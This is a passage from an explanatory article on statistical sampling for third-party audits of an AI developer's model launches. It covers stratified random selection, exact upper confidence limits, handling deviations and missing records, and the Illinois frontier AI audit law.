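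Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. The overall rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, which the PCAOB's staff treat as a sign of better audits. They may be right, since firms had increased training and supervision. But the PCAOB cautions that results are not necessarily comparable over time, and a change in the mix of selections could produce a similar fall. Suppose half of risk-based selections and a fifth of random ones are deficient. If 80% of selections are risk-based, the combined rate is 44%. If that share drops to 60%, the rate falls to 38%, even though no audit has improved.

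The remedy is to report the two groups separately, which is why the PCAOB charts deficiency rates by selection method. The random group better represents ordinary audits, and the gap between the groups suggests how well the inspectors recognise risk. If the rates were equal, the risk analysis would be adding little. An auditor of launches should likewise separate the five launches chosen by judgment from the 16 random ones in every table the board sees.

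Even when the PCAOB selects an audit at random, its inspectors generally concentrate on the more complex or risky areas, so they may still be choosing which parts to inspect by judgment. The same would happen if an auditor drew launches at random and then tested only the control most likely to have failed in each. The resulting failure rate would depend on the auditor's choice of control as well as on the developer's launches.

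### Tax audits and workplace inspections

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run both targeted and random audits. It uses scoring formulas to find returns that are likely to understate the tax owed. Targeted audits are a poor basis for estimating how much tax goes unpaid across the country because they concentrate on suspicious returns. The IRS uses its National Research Program for that estimate. The program audits a random sample of returns, with different chances of selection for different kinds of taxpayer. The IRS also uses the results to update its scoring formulas, which improves its targeted audits.

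Random audits cost money and bother many people who have paid what they owe. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether a single set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate its total. Their method predicts how much tax each return understates and groups the returns by that prediction. Returns with higher predictions are more likely to be selected, but every return has some chance. Because those chances are known, the researchers can correct for them when estimating the total. In tests on past data from the random programme, the method found a similar amount of unpaid tax to methods designed mainly to find it, and its estimate of the total was unbiased.

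An auditor of launches could borrow this idea and give suspicious launches a high chance of selection instead of a certain one. With only 56 launches, though, the correction would make the estimate unstable, because a deviation in a launch with a one in ten chance of selection would count as ten deviations. The auditor would also find it hard to explain to a board why the February update was left to chance after customers had complained about it. It is easier to defend picking five launches with certainty and making a separate random draw.

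Research on workplace safety has also tested whether inspections prevent harm. One programme at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates, then allocated some of the inspections among them at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this randomness to compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that by chance were not inspected. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

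They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries other ways of choosing workplaces would have prevented. OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where the model predicted that an inspection would prevent the most. It would have done nearly as well by inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries. This is good evidence that targeting can work much better than a simple list of past offenders. However, the researchers could show this only because OSHA had made part of its selection at random.

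### Too few launches to learn from

Tax collectors and safety inspectors can learn which signs predict trouble from thousands of past inspections. The invented developer has only 60 launches a year, with perhaps three deviations among the 56 in the lower tiers. Machine learning would be useless on so few cases, and even a simple comparison is unreliable.

Suppose the auditor finds deviations in two of the five picks (40%) and one of the 16 random launches (about 6%). This gap is weak evidence that the auditor's judgment works. If the warning signs were worthless and the three deviations had fallen among the 21 tested launches by chance, the picks would still have included at least two of them 13% of the time. A second year with identical results would reduce that probability to about 2%, but by then the developer may have replaced its release process, and staff may have learned which signs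 the auditor looks for.

The auditor also could not measure whether audits make launches safer, because an effect as large as that of OSHA inspections would only reduce deviations from three a year to about 2.75.

Auditors at several developers could learn faster by pooling their results. Five companies of this size would supply 300 launches a year, and a sign such as short testing time means much the same at each. But the companies' rules differ, so the auditors would first have to agree on what counts as a deviation. They would also have to persuade competitors to share records of their failures.

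Launch auditors also differ from OSHA and the IRS in what they measure, and a larger data set would not change that. OSHA counts injuries and the IRS counts unpaid tax, so each can learn to predict what it wants to reduce. A launch auditor counts deviations, most of which hurt nobody. With enough data, a model trained on past audits could become very good at predicting which teams forget to file their minutes and still be of little use for identifying dangerous launches.

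## Sampling the lower tiers at random and combining the results

An auditor who has tested every frontier launch can still draw a conclusion about the whole year's launches if they randomly choose which of the others to test. The five launches picked by judgment complicate the calculation, so we first assume that the auditor makes no such picks. All 21 remaining places then go to 8 of the 16 middle launches and 13 of the 40 minor ones, chosen at random.

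### Neyman on random and purposive selection

Early survey statisticians disagreed about whether a sample had to be random. According to Brewer's history of survey sampling, the International Statistical Institute accepted both random and purposive selection in 1925. In purposive selection, the researcher chooses groups that together seem to resemble the whole population.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that random sampling was better than purposive selection. His main example came from Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep. They picked 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, such as the birth rate, matched the national averages. The sample matched the country satisfactorily on those seven averages but often poorly on other characteristics.

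Neyman explained that estimates from a purposive sample depend on assumptions about how the chosen characteristics relate to everything else, and that checking those assumptions requires an extensive enquiry. Such a sample may give excellent results, but he credited those to intuition and luck. With random sampling, a statistician needs no prior knowledge of the population to calculate how often the conclusions will be wrong. Neyman recommended dividing the population into strata and sampling at random within each one, which he considered the only method advisable for general use. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a later history, credits him with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

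His objection applies even more strongly to an auditor who hand-picks suspicious launches, because the auditor is looking for launches that differ from the rest, while Gini and Galvani were trying to find districts that resembled the country. The objection doesn't apply to the frontier tier, where the auditor tests every launch and so doesn't have to estimate results for untested ones.

Auditing standards allow the same combination. The PCAOB lets auditors test some items in full and counts stratified random sampling as random-based selection. All seven firms in the FRC's review let their teams test "key items" first and then sample the rest. The FRC's inspectors found that teams rarely recorded why an item was key, and when they did, they usually gave a size threshold without justifying it. An auditor of AI launches can avoid this problem by writing down the frontier criteria before selection.

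### One estimate from three tiers

To estimate the deviation rate for the year, the auditor works out the rate in each tier and weights it by the tier's share of all launches:

p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

Here N_h is the number of launches in tier h, N is the number in the whole year, and p_h is the share of tested launches in that tier that were deviations. Suppose the auditor finds a missing sign-off on one frontier launch and one middle launch, and none among the minor launches. The estimate is

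(4/60 × 1/4) + (16/60 × 1/8) + (40/60 × 0/13) = 3/60 = 5%.

The deviation in the frontier tier counts once because the auditor tested the whole tier, and the one in the middle tier counts twice because the auditor tested half of it. A deviation in the minor tier would have counted about three times, because the auditor tested about a third of that tier.

Dividing the two deviations by the 25 tests and reporting a rate of 8% would be wrong, because the tests cover all of the frontier tier but only a third of the minor tier, which gives the upper tiers too much weight. For errors in an account, the PCAOB likewise requires the auditor to project each group's errors separately, add the projections together, and then add the errors found in items examined in full.

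The combined rate makes sense only if a deviation means the same thing in every tier. Suppose specialists rerun the capability tests for the frontier launches and find that the developer reported a score for the wrong version of a model. The same failure would go unnoticed in a minor launch if the auditor read only dates and meeting minutes there. The combined rate should include only the checks that the auditor made on all 25 launches, and the auditor should report the frontier reruns separately.

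Election auditors also combine samples from different groups. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) describes a method that allows a different statistical test for each group of ballots, which helps when voters use different voting technologies. The method then combines the results to test whether the reported winner really won.

### When the usual margin of error disappears

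Now suppose that all 25 launches pass. The estimated rate is 0%, and the auditor needs an upper limit to go with it.

*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) reviews the classic method, which puts a margin on either side of the estimate based on its variance. The auditor has to estimate that variance from the sample, usually as

Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / (n_h − 1)

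where n_h is the number of launches tested in tier h. If no tier has a deviation, every p_h is zero, so every term is zero and so is the margin. The auditor would be reporting a rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty, when nobody had tested 35 of the launches.

The method can also fail when errors are rare. *A Novel Convolution-Based Stratified Attribute Estimator for QRE Determination* (Goldwasser, 2026) simulated samples of research projects for which a company might claim a US tax credit. Each sample of 30 included the four largest of the company's 921 projects and 26 others drawn at random from three strata. When 95% of projects outside the top group qualified, a standard variance-based limit overstated the qualifying amount in 28.3% of samples, though it should have done so in at most 5%. When a sample contained no errors, the method accepted the full claim.

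This is a familiar problem in surveys. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* notes that survey researchers use intervals based on the normal distribution even when they have found very few cases, and proposes a replacement. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* addresses the problem for uses such as auditing insurance claims, where there are so many claims that auditors can review only a small sample. An auditor with 56 launches outside the frontier tier doesn't need an approximation, because the exact probabilities are easy to calculate.

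### The exact limit for the year

The auditor can start with each tier on its own, using the earlier method for a clean sample. If four of the 16 middle launches were deviations, the probability that all four fell among the eight untested launches would be

8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 × 5/13 = 3.8%.

If there were three deviations, the sample would miss all of them 10% of the time, so the upper limit for the middle tier is 3 of 16 at 95% confidence. In the minor tier, the sample would miss all of seven deviations 4.8% of the time and all of six 7.7% of the time, so the limit is 6 of 40. The frontier tier needs no limit, because the auditor knows that none of the four was a deviation.

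A limit of nine for the year, found by adding 3 and 6, is too pessimistic. The auditor would miss nine deviations split that way only if both tiers' samples missed them. The two draws are independent, so the probability of this is 10% times 7.7%, or about 0.8%.

The right approach is to take each possible total for the year and find the arrangement that the samples would be most likely to miss.

| Deviations in the year | Middle | Minor | Probability that both samples are clean |
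|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Six | 1 | 5 | 6.1% |
| Six | 2 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Seven | 0 | 7 | 4.8% |
| Seven | 1 | 6 | 3.9% |

At least one arrangement of six deviations would go undetected more than 5% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out six. Every arrangement of seven, including those not in the table, would go undetected less than 5% of the time. The joint limit is therefore 6 of 60, or 10%.

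This is Goldwasser's method with launches in place of dollars. In her simulations with samples of 30, its limits were wrong at most 3.2% of the time. She warns that the method could do worse if the larger projects within a stratum were more likely to fail, but that problem doesn't arise when the auditor counts every launch equally.

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples* describes a similar approach by Wendell and Schmee (1996), and an alternative called Wright's method, which adds separate limits together. To be 95% confident that both limits hold, the auditor has to calculate each at about 97.5% confidence. This raises the limits to 4 and 8 launches, for a total of 12, twice the joint limit.

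The same arithmetic applies if the auditor also reports the tier limits. The limits of 3 and 6 each have 95% confidence, but the chance that at least one is wrong can be almost 10%. The auditor should decide before testing which limit will be the main conclusion.

A simple random sample of 25 launches with no deviations gives a limit of five of 60, one lower than the joint limit. The joint limit is higher because the auditor samples the two lower tiers separately, not because of testing the whole frontier tier. If the auditor drew the other 21 launches from the two lower tiers as a single group, finding no deviations would also give a limit of five, though only just, since the sample would miss all the deviations 4.999% of the time if there were six. Sampling the tiers separately lowers a minor launch's chance of selection from 37.5% to 32.5%, and the auditor has to allow for the possibility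 that every deviation was in a minor launch.

Strata usually make estimates more precise, but *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) points out that stratified sampling can do worse than simple random sampling even when the statistician divides the sample among the strata in the best possible way. The gap also widens when the sample contains a deviation. If one of the 13 minor launches is a deviation, the joint limit rises to 11, compared with eight for one deviation in a simple random sample of 25.

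In return for the higher limit, the auditor gets a definite answer for the frontier tier and a useful limit for the middle tier. That seems like a good trade for a developer whose most serious risks come from a few launches.

### Dividing the tests between the lower tiers

The simplest way to divide the 21 tests is in proportion to the size of each tier, which gives six to the middle tier and 15 to the minor tier. Every launch outside the frontier tier then has the same 37.5% chance of selection.

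Neyman showed that dividing the tests among strata in proportion to each stratum's size multiplied by its spread can make the estimate more precise. Spread means how much the items in a stratum differ from one another. For a yes-or-no property, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the deviation rate. It is greatest when half the launches fail and zero when all or none do, in which case one test would be enough to describe the tier.

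Suppose the auditor expects, based on last year's audit, deviation rates of 10% in the middle tier and 4% in the minor tier. The spreads are then 0.30 and about 0.20. Multiplying them by the tier sizes gives 4.8 and 7.8, and dividing 21 tests in that ratio puts eight in the middle tier and 13 in the minor tier.

The auditor can also weight the tiers by possible harm. If a failure in a middle launch seems three times as serious as one in a minor launch, the weights are 16 × 3 = 48 and 40 × 1 = 40. The middle tier then gets 11 tests and the minor tier 10.

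The table gives the 95% limits when all four frontier launches pass and neither random sample contains a deviation.

| Allocation | Middle launches tested | Minor launches tested | Limit for middle tier | Limit for minor tier | Joint limit for all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 15 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 40 | 6 (10%) |
| Neyman | 8 | 13 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 40 | 6 (10%) |
| Risk-weighted | 11 | 10 | 2 of 16 | 9 of 40 | 9 (15%) |

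The Neyman allocation is the best choice here, mainly because it lowers the middle tier's limit from five to three without raising the joint limit. It was designed to reduce the standard error of the estimate, but here that error is only slightly smaller, by less than 4%, than under proportional allocation. Risk-weighting makes sense if the board cares much more about the middle tier than about the year as a whole, but it leaves three quarters of the minor launches untested.

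Neyman cautioned that his formula can give a less precise estimate than proportional allocation if the guesses about spread are wrong. He thought proportional allocation was the best general advice when a survey has many purposes, or when nobody knows yet what they will be. An auditor testing four controls with one sample is in a similar position, because the tier with the most missing sign-offs may not be the one with the most missing reports.

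The formula also doesn't work for a control that the auditor expects never to fail. The expected failure rate is zero, so the spread is zero and the formula assigns no tests. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026), which is about checking whether database records refer to the same person or thing, handles a similar problem by keeping planning rates between 5% and 95%. If the auditor uses 5% for both lower tiers, the formula gives the proportional allocation of six and 15.

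Minor launches are so numerous that, together, they could contain as many deviations as the frontier launches, and skipping the minor tier would miss them all. A 5% deviation rate among 40 minor launches gives two deviations, as many as if half of the four frontier launches failed. Neyman made a similar point about a survey of Polish workers, in which some districts had a high share of workers and others very few. He warned against always leaving out the districts with few workers, because together they could contain as many workers as the other districts.

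### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to use the auditor's time, assuming that every tested launch passes.

| Design | Tests used | What the auditor knows about the frontier tier | 95% upper limit for all 60 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 25 | Results for 1.7 of the four launches on average, and for none in one draw out of nine | 5 (8.3%) |
| Frontier launches only | 4 | Results for all four | None; 56 launches untested |
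| Frontier launches and 21 chosen by judgment | 25 | Results for all four | None; 35 launches untested |
| Frontier launches and random samples of 8 middle and 13 minor launches | 25 | Results for all four | 6 (10%) |

Testing only the frontier tier is cheap, and it could be the right choice if the board has asked only about that tier. It becomes a problem when someone applies the result to all of the year's launches. Goldwasser describes a similar shortcut in *Kapur v. Commissioner* (2024), where a taxpayer claiming a research credit proposed to limit the evidence to two large projects that made up 72% of the potential spending. The US Tax Court rejected the proposal and disallowed the claim.

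The third design can be the most misleading. It uses as many tests as the fourth and may look more thorough, but it provides no limit for the other 35 launches because of the rule against projecting from hand-picked launches.

The choice between the first and fourth designs depends on how much the auditor trusts the tier assignments. A dangerous launch wrongly placed in the minor tier is more likely to be selected in a simple random sample than in a sample drawn at that tier's rate. If a second reviewer has checked the assignments, the fourth design is usually better.

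### Selection by risk score

Launches in the same tier have the same chance of selection, although a middle-tier launch that gave a model new tools may worry the auditor more than one that changed its tone. The auditor could instead give every launch a risk score and make its chance of selection proportional to the score. The PCAOB accepts sampling "with probability proportional to size" as a form of random-based selection. The risk score would replace the recorded amounts that financial auditors use to measure size.

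Suppose each frontier launch scores 10, each middle launch 3 and each minor launch 1. The scores add up to 40 + 48 + 40 = 128. With 25 places, a frontier launch would have a selection chance of 25 × 10/128, or 195%. That is more than certainty, so the auditor takes all four and starts again with 21 places and a total score of 88:

- a middle launch has a chance of 21 × 3/88, or 72%;
- a minor launch has a chance of 21 × 1/88, or 24%.

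The auditor can draw the sample by shuffling the 56 launches and laying them end to end, giving each a length equal to its score, to form a line 88 units long. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first 4.19 units, then puts a mark there and every 4.19 units after it, which makes 21 marks. The sample is the launches under the marks. Middle launches are three times as long as minor ones, so they are three times as likely to be selected.

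To estimate the number of deviations in the year, the auditor weights each deviation found by the inverse of its launch's chance of being selected. A frontier deviation counts as 1, a middle deviation as 1/0.72, or about 1.4, and a minor deviation as about 4.2. If the sample contained one middle and one minor deviation, the estimate would be 5.6 launches, or 9.3% of the 60.

This works because each deviation adds one to the estimate on average. For example, a minor launch that was a deviation has a 24% chance of being sampled, in which case it adds 4.2, and otherwise it adds nothing. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the scores are poor guides to risk. However, every launch needs some chance of selection, so no launch can have a score of zero.

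Bad scores can still make the estimate very imprecise. If three minor launches were the year's only deviations, the sample would miss all three more than 40% of the time, and the estimate would be zero. If it included one, the estimate would be 4.2. Doubling the middle tier's score from 3 to 6 would make each minor deviation in the sample count as 6.5 instead of 4.2, even though the launches were the same.

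The auditor also can't use the scores to say how much risk the sample covered. The auditor invented the scores, so a claim that the sample covered 70% of the year's risk would have no meaning outside the scoring system.

When every launch in a tier has the same score, this method is nearly the same as the risk-weighted allocation, and it samples an average of 11.5 middle and 9.5 minor launches. Because it is more complicated and gives a similar limit, tiers with fixed sample sizes are probably the better choice for a list of 60 launches. Risk scores are more useful for a developer with several hundred launches and good information about each.

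### Drawing the sample as launches arrive

The sampling described so far requires a complete list of launches, which exists only at the end of the year. By then, logs from January may be gone and the people who ran the tests may have left. If the auditor draws the whole sample in September instead, launches from October to December can't be selected and the results can't be projected to them. The PCAOB says the method should ideally be able to select items from the entire period under audit.

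The solution is to decide in January how likely a launch in each tier is to be tested, and then make a separate draw for each launch. The auditor sets the chance at 100% for frontier launches, 50% for middle launches and 32.5% for minor launches. If the developer makes as many launches as expected, the average number of tests will be 4 + 8 + 13 = 25.

Before the year begins, the auditor generates a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The first number belongs to the first launch in the deployment log, the second number to the second launch, and so on. The auditor tests a middle launch if its number is below 0.5 and a minor launch if its number is below 0.325.

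Suppose the May 14 update was the year's 22nd launch and the 22nd number is 0.41. The update goes into the sample as a middle launch, but it would not as a minor launch. The auditor therefore has to record the tier before looking up the number. Otherwise, anyone who had seen the number could keep the launch out of the sample by moving it down a tier.

The auditor should control the random numbers, because whoever does can redraw until the sample looks good. Goldwasser simulated taxpayers who drew 50 random samples and kept the one with the largest projects. This raised the rate at which one common estimation method overstated the qualifying amount from less than 5% to as much as 50.4%. The tax rules require taxpayers to report the starting value of the random number generator only for the sample they use, so nobody can detect the 49 they discarded.

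Goldwasser considers yes-or-no methods safe from this kind of manipulation because nobody knows at the outset which projects will fail. That reasoning is weaker for launches, since a release team may know that it skipped a sign-off. To protect the draw from manipulation by anyone, including the auditor, the auditor can give the board a cryptographic fingerprint of the list of numbers in January. At the end of the year, the board checks that the list still matches the fingerprint.

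Drawing each launch separately makes the workload unpredictable. The 56 lower-tier launches would produce 21 tests on average, but any number from about 14 to 28 would be unsurprising. The auditor needs to budget some spare time or draw in small blocks, such as one of every two middle-tier launches. Blocks keep the number of tests steady, but if staff learn that the auditor chose the first launch in a pair, they know the second won't be tested. The auditor should reveal the selections only after both launches in the pair are out, and rely on the records saved automatically on each launch day.

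The auditor can still use the exact method for the upper limit when the sample size varies. If the year ends with seven middle and 15 minor launches in the sample, the auditor uses those numbers, because every set of that size within each tier was equally likely to be drawn.

If the developer launches more models than expected, the auditor can also lower the chance of selecting later launches, as long as the auditor makes the change before their draws and records it. If the chance for minor launches falls from 32.5% to 20% on July 1, a deviation found in a minor launch from the first half of the year counts as about three launches in the estimate, and one from the second half counts as five. The auditor treats the two halves as separate groups when calculating the upper limit.

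### Keeping judgmental picks out of the projection

The plan can also include the five launches picked by judgment, three middle and two minor. The auditor takes them off the list before the random draw and treats them as a group tested in full, like the frontier tier. The auditor then draws five of the remaining 13 middle launches and 11 of the remaining 38 minor launches at random. The total is still 25 tests.

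If all 25 launches pass, the joint limit is 7 of 60, or 11.7%. That is one launch higher than if all 21 places went to random samples, a small increase that is worth accepting to look into the February complaints and the tester's objection in May.

An auditor who finds deviations must keep the groups separate when estimating the total. Suppose two of the five picks and one of the 11 random minor launches are deviations. Each pick represents only itself, so the picks add two. The random deviation represents 38/11, or about 3.5 launches. The estimate for the year is 5.5 launches, or 9.1%. Pooling the 21 lower-tier tests and projecting their three deviations to all 56 launches would have given an estimate of eight.

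Some reasons to pick a launch emerge only after its random draw. An engineer might report in November that a team had backdated the approval for a March launch. If that launch is in the random sample, it stays there and its result counts as part of that sample. If it isn't, the auditor tests it as an extra and reports the result separately.

The simplest way to handle such late picks is to leave them in the population the random sample was drawn from. Removing them only when they turn out to be deviations would make the remaining launches look better than they were. If all five picks had come late, the random samples of five and 11 would represent the full 16 middle and 40 minor launches, and a clean result would give a joint limit of eight instead of seven. That limit covers the late picks too, so a backdated approval found among them would count toward the eight and not raise the limit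 to nine.

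## Responding to failed tests and wording the conclusion

How an auditor reports a missing sign-off depends on how they chose the launch. In the frontier tier, the missing sign-off is one failure among four known results. In a random sample, it is also evidence about untested launches. If the auditor picked the launch by judgment, the missing sign-off is evidence about that launch alone.

### Reporting a deviation

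Suppose the auditor tests all four frontier launches and finds that the release committee approved one before its capability tests had finished. The auditor names the launch and reports one deviation in four. The auditor does not need to project a deviation rate for frontier launches, because the audit tested all of them.

The auditor then looks for the cause. Suppose the committee relied on a dashboard that marks testing as complete when the last test starts, not when it ends. The developer introduced the dashboard in June and also relied on it for nine lower-tier launches. Three of these were in the random samples and passed. The auditor tests the other six on top of the planned 25 and finds two more deviations.

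The auditor chose those six launches for a reason, so the two deviations found among them can't be used to estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. Together with the frontier deviation, they do show that at least three of the year's launches were deviations. If the random samples of eight middle and 13 minor launches were clean, the upper limit for the 56 lower-tier launches is still six, or seven for the year once the frontier deviation is added. The auditor can then report at least three deviations and, at 95% confidence, at most seven.

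The auditor has to project any deviation in a random sample onto the population it was drawn from, even if the deviation looks trivial. If one of the 13 sampled minor launches has no sign-off, it represents 40/13 launches, so the best estimate is about three deviations in the minor tier. The upper limit on deviations for the year rises from 6 to 11 of the 60 launches. If there were 11 deviations, all in the minor tier, a sample of 13 would contain at most one 5.3% of the time, so the auditor can't rule out 11. With 12, the probability falls to 3.3%.

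The auditor should project the failure onto the 27 untested minor launches even if the developer objects that it was a one-off, for example because the team lead was ill and the deputy forgot. The objection may be true, but the untested launches may have had one-off problems of their own, and the sample measures how often staff miss the sign-off for any reason.

When an auditor finds a deviation in a launch picked by judgment, the auditor reports the count and the reason for the pick, but no rate. If the responsible body never saw the tester's objection to the May 14 update, the auditor could write: "We picked five launches because of warning signs, and one of them was a deviation." Adding "20%" would encourage the board to apply that figure to other launches, which is the misreading the PCAOB warns about for its own inspection results. The auditor still looks for the cause and counts the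 deviation towards the year's minimum.

### Missing records

Under paragraph .40 of the PCAOB's AS 2315, the auditor ordinarily counts a launch with missing records as a deviation and should also consider why they are missing. If the auditor dropped such launches from the sample instead, a team could avoid a deviation by losing the evidence. The rule can still seem harsh, since staff may have done the work and lost the file.

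Suppose two of the 13 sampled minor launches have no files and the other 11 pass. If the auditor drops the two, the estimate is zero deviations among the 40 minor launches, with an upper limit of 8. If the auditor counts them as deviations, the estimate is about six, with an upper limit of 14. By dropping them, the auditor assumes that launches with missing files are no worse than the rest, which is doubtful because a team that skips its paperwork may skip other steps too.

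Before counting a launch as a deviation, the auditor should look for other evidence of approval. If the minutes are gone, the release system may have recorded who approved the launch and when. If the auditor finds none, the report should separate "we found no evidence of approval" from "the committee did not approve this launch", although both count toward the deviation rate.

A developer may also have the records but refuse to show them to outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system of third-party audits for the most advanced developers, recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For a launch test, this would mean treating the withheld file like a missing one and stating in the report that the developer withheld it.

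### Why the cause matters

Paragraph .42 of AS 2315 requires the auditor to judge whether a deviation occurred because staff misunderstood an instruction, were careless or acted deliberately. The auditor also considers how the deviation affects the rest of the audit.

Three explanations for the missing sign-off in the minor tier would all give the same projection, about three launches, but the auditor should respond differently to each.

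- *The deputy forgot.* The auditor checks whether the developer has a reminder or a block in its release software, and recommends one if not.
- *The release software skips the approval check for any update smaller than a certain size.* Every small update is exposed, so the auditor lists them and tests them all, as with the dashboard.
- *Someone backdated the approval.* The launches that passed are now in doubt as well, because a well-forged approval looks like a real one.

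The PCAOB notes that finding an irregularity (an older auditing term for deliberate wrongdoing) ordinarily calls for a broader response than finding an error. After finding a backdated approval, the auditor should recheck the tests that passed against records that the launch teams can't edit, because the upper limit on the failure rate is unreliable until then.

### Changing the sample after a failure

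If an auditor finds a single deviation and tests a few more launches in the hope that it was bad luck, the probability of a wrong conclusion changes, even if the extra launches are chosen at random.

The simple random sample of 25 from 60 launches makes this easy to calculate. Suppose six launches were deviations, and the auditor plans to report "fewer than six" only if the sample is clean. The sample would be clean 3.2% of the time, so this is the risk of a wrong conclusion. Now suppose the auditor allows one replacement. The sample contains exactly one deviation 16.2% of the time, and a launch drawn to replace it passes with probability 30/35. The risk becomes

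3.2% + 16.2% × 30/35 = 17.1%.

The table compares this with other ways of changing the sample.

| What the auditor does | Chance of reporting "fewer than six" when there were six |
|---|---|
| Tests 25 and requires all to pass | 3.2% |
| Replaces one failed launch with another random one | 17.1% |
| Draws a whole new sample of 25 if the first contains a deviation | 6.4% |
| Tests nine more after finding exactly one deviation, and requires all nine to pass | 6.5% |
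| Plans from the start to test 12 more after finding exactly one, and requires all 12 to pass | 4.9% |

The mistake in the fourth row is the easiest to make in good faith. If the auditor had planned from the start to test 34 launches and allow one deviation, the risk would have been 4.9%. But an auditor who stops at 25 when the sample is clean and continues to 34 when it isn't has two chances to pass the control, and the usual formula accounts for only one of them. Extending a sample is fine if the auditor writes down the rule beforehand and makes the extension large enough.

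Testing every remaining launch is also legitimate. After finding a deviation in the minor tier, the auditor could test the other 27 minor launches and replace the projection with an exact count. This may take only a few days if the check is as quick as looking up an approval date.

Under paragraph .43 of AS 2315, a financial auditor should reconsider how much to test the accounts directly if the sample doesn't support relying on a control. The nearest equivalent for launches is to have specialists retest the models themselves, starting with those whose release files are worst. That is much more expensive, but it checks whether any of those models is dangerous, which is presumably what the board cares about most.

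### What each design allows the auditor to write

For each of the four designs compared earlier, the table gives a conclusion that the tests would support if every tested launch passed, and a tempting conclusion that they wouldn't support.

| Design | A conclusion the tests support | A tempting conclusion they don't support |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample of 25 | "We found no deviations in 25 launches drawn at random. At 95% confidence, at most five of the year's 60 launches were deviations." | "The control was effective for all launches." |
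| Frontier launches only | "None of the four frontier launches was a deviation. We did not test the other 56." | "The developer followed its release rules this year." |
| Frontier launches and 21 chosen by judgment | "We found no deviations in the 25 launches tested. We draw no conclusion about the other 35." | "We tested the riskiest launches and found nothing, so the rest are sound." |
| Frontier launches and random samples of the lower tiers | "None of the four frontier launches was a deviation. At 95% confidence, at most six of all 60 were." | "At most 10% of launches in any tier were deviations." |

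The 10% limit applies to the year as a whole, so it can't be used for a single tier. The separate limits are 3 of 16 (19%) for the middle tier and 6 of 40 (15%) for the minor tier.

Even when the test results are good, "operated as prescribed" is safer and more accurate than "effective", which a board could take to mean that the control dealt with the danger.

Now suppose the auditor used the fourth design and found a deviation in one frontier launch and another in one of the 13 minor launches. The conclusion might read:

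> The deployment logs list 60 launches for the year. We tested whether the responsible body approved each selected launch before anyone used it. One of the four frontier launches had no such approval. We also drew eight middle and 13 minor launches at random, and one of the minor launches had no such approval. We estimate that about four of the 60 launches lacked prior approval and, at 95% confidence, that no more than 12 did. These results do not support relying on this control at the tolerable rate of 10% that the board accepted in January.

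The sample is too small to show whether the true rate of missing approvals is within the tolerable rate of 10%. The estimate for the year is about 7%, but the upper limit is 20%. A manager might prefer to write that 8% of the tested launches lacked approval, which is within the tolerable rate. But that figure pools tiers that the auditor tested at different rates, and the number to compare with the tolerable rate is the upper limit. It would also be wrong to write that the control failed in a fifth of launches. The missing approval for a frontier model is serious whatever the rate.

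The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording the developer's responses so that readers can see what it objected to and how the auditors answered. If the committee approves the frontier model retrospectively in December, the auditor can mention the approval as a remedy, but the launch remains a deviation.

### The Illinois audit law

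Illinois was the third US state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

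The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model they make available to others. The auditor examines compliance with all these requirements, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the results.

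The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and the audit's methodology. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name the standards. If the phrase means what it does in accounting, established rules on sampling would probably apply.

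The Act contains no rule on which launches to test, how many, or whether to choose them at random. An auditor who tested only the four frontier launches and one who tested 25 drawn at random could both argue that they had complied. A reader could tell which approach an auditor had used only from the description of the methodology, and the developer may redact parts of the published report to protect trade secrets or security.

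The population may also be smaller than the invented developer's 60 launches, because the Act covers only models above the compute threshold, and a new small model may fall below it. An update to a very large model is still in scope, because the compute used for later modifications is added to that of the original training run.

"Substantially complied" is undefined too. Suppose the developer followed its rules on 59 of 60 launches but released its most capable model without the required tests. It complied 98% of the time, but few people would call that substantial compliance. The auditor should decide before testing which failures would be material regardless of the compliance rate. Otherwise the auditor will have to decide while arguing with the developer, which can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of its own framework and $3 million for each later one.

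The Act also prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with the framework, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reported an auditor's finding of "no deviations in the 25 launches tested" as "auditors confirmed that every launch complied" might well break that rule.

### The EU's sampling rule for online platforms

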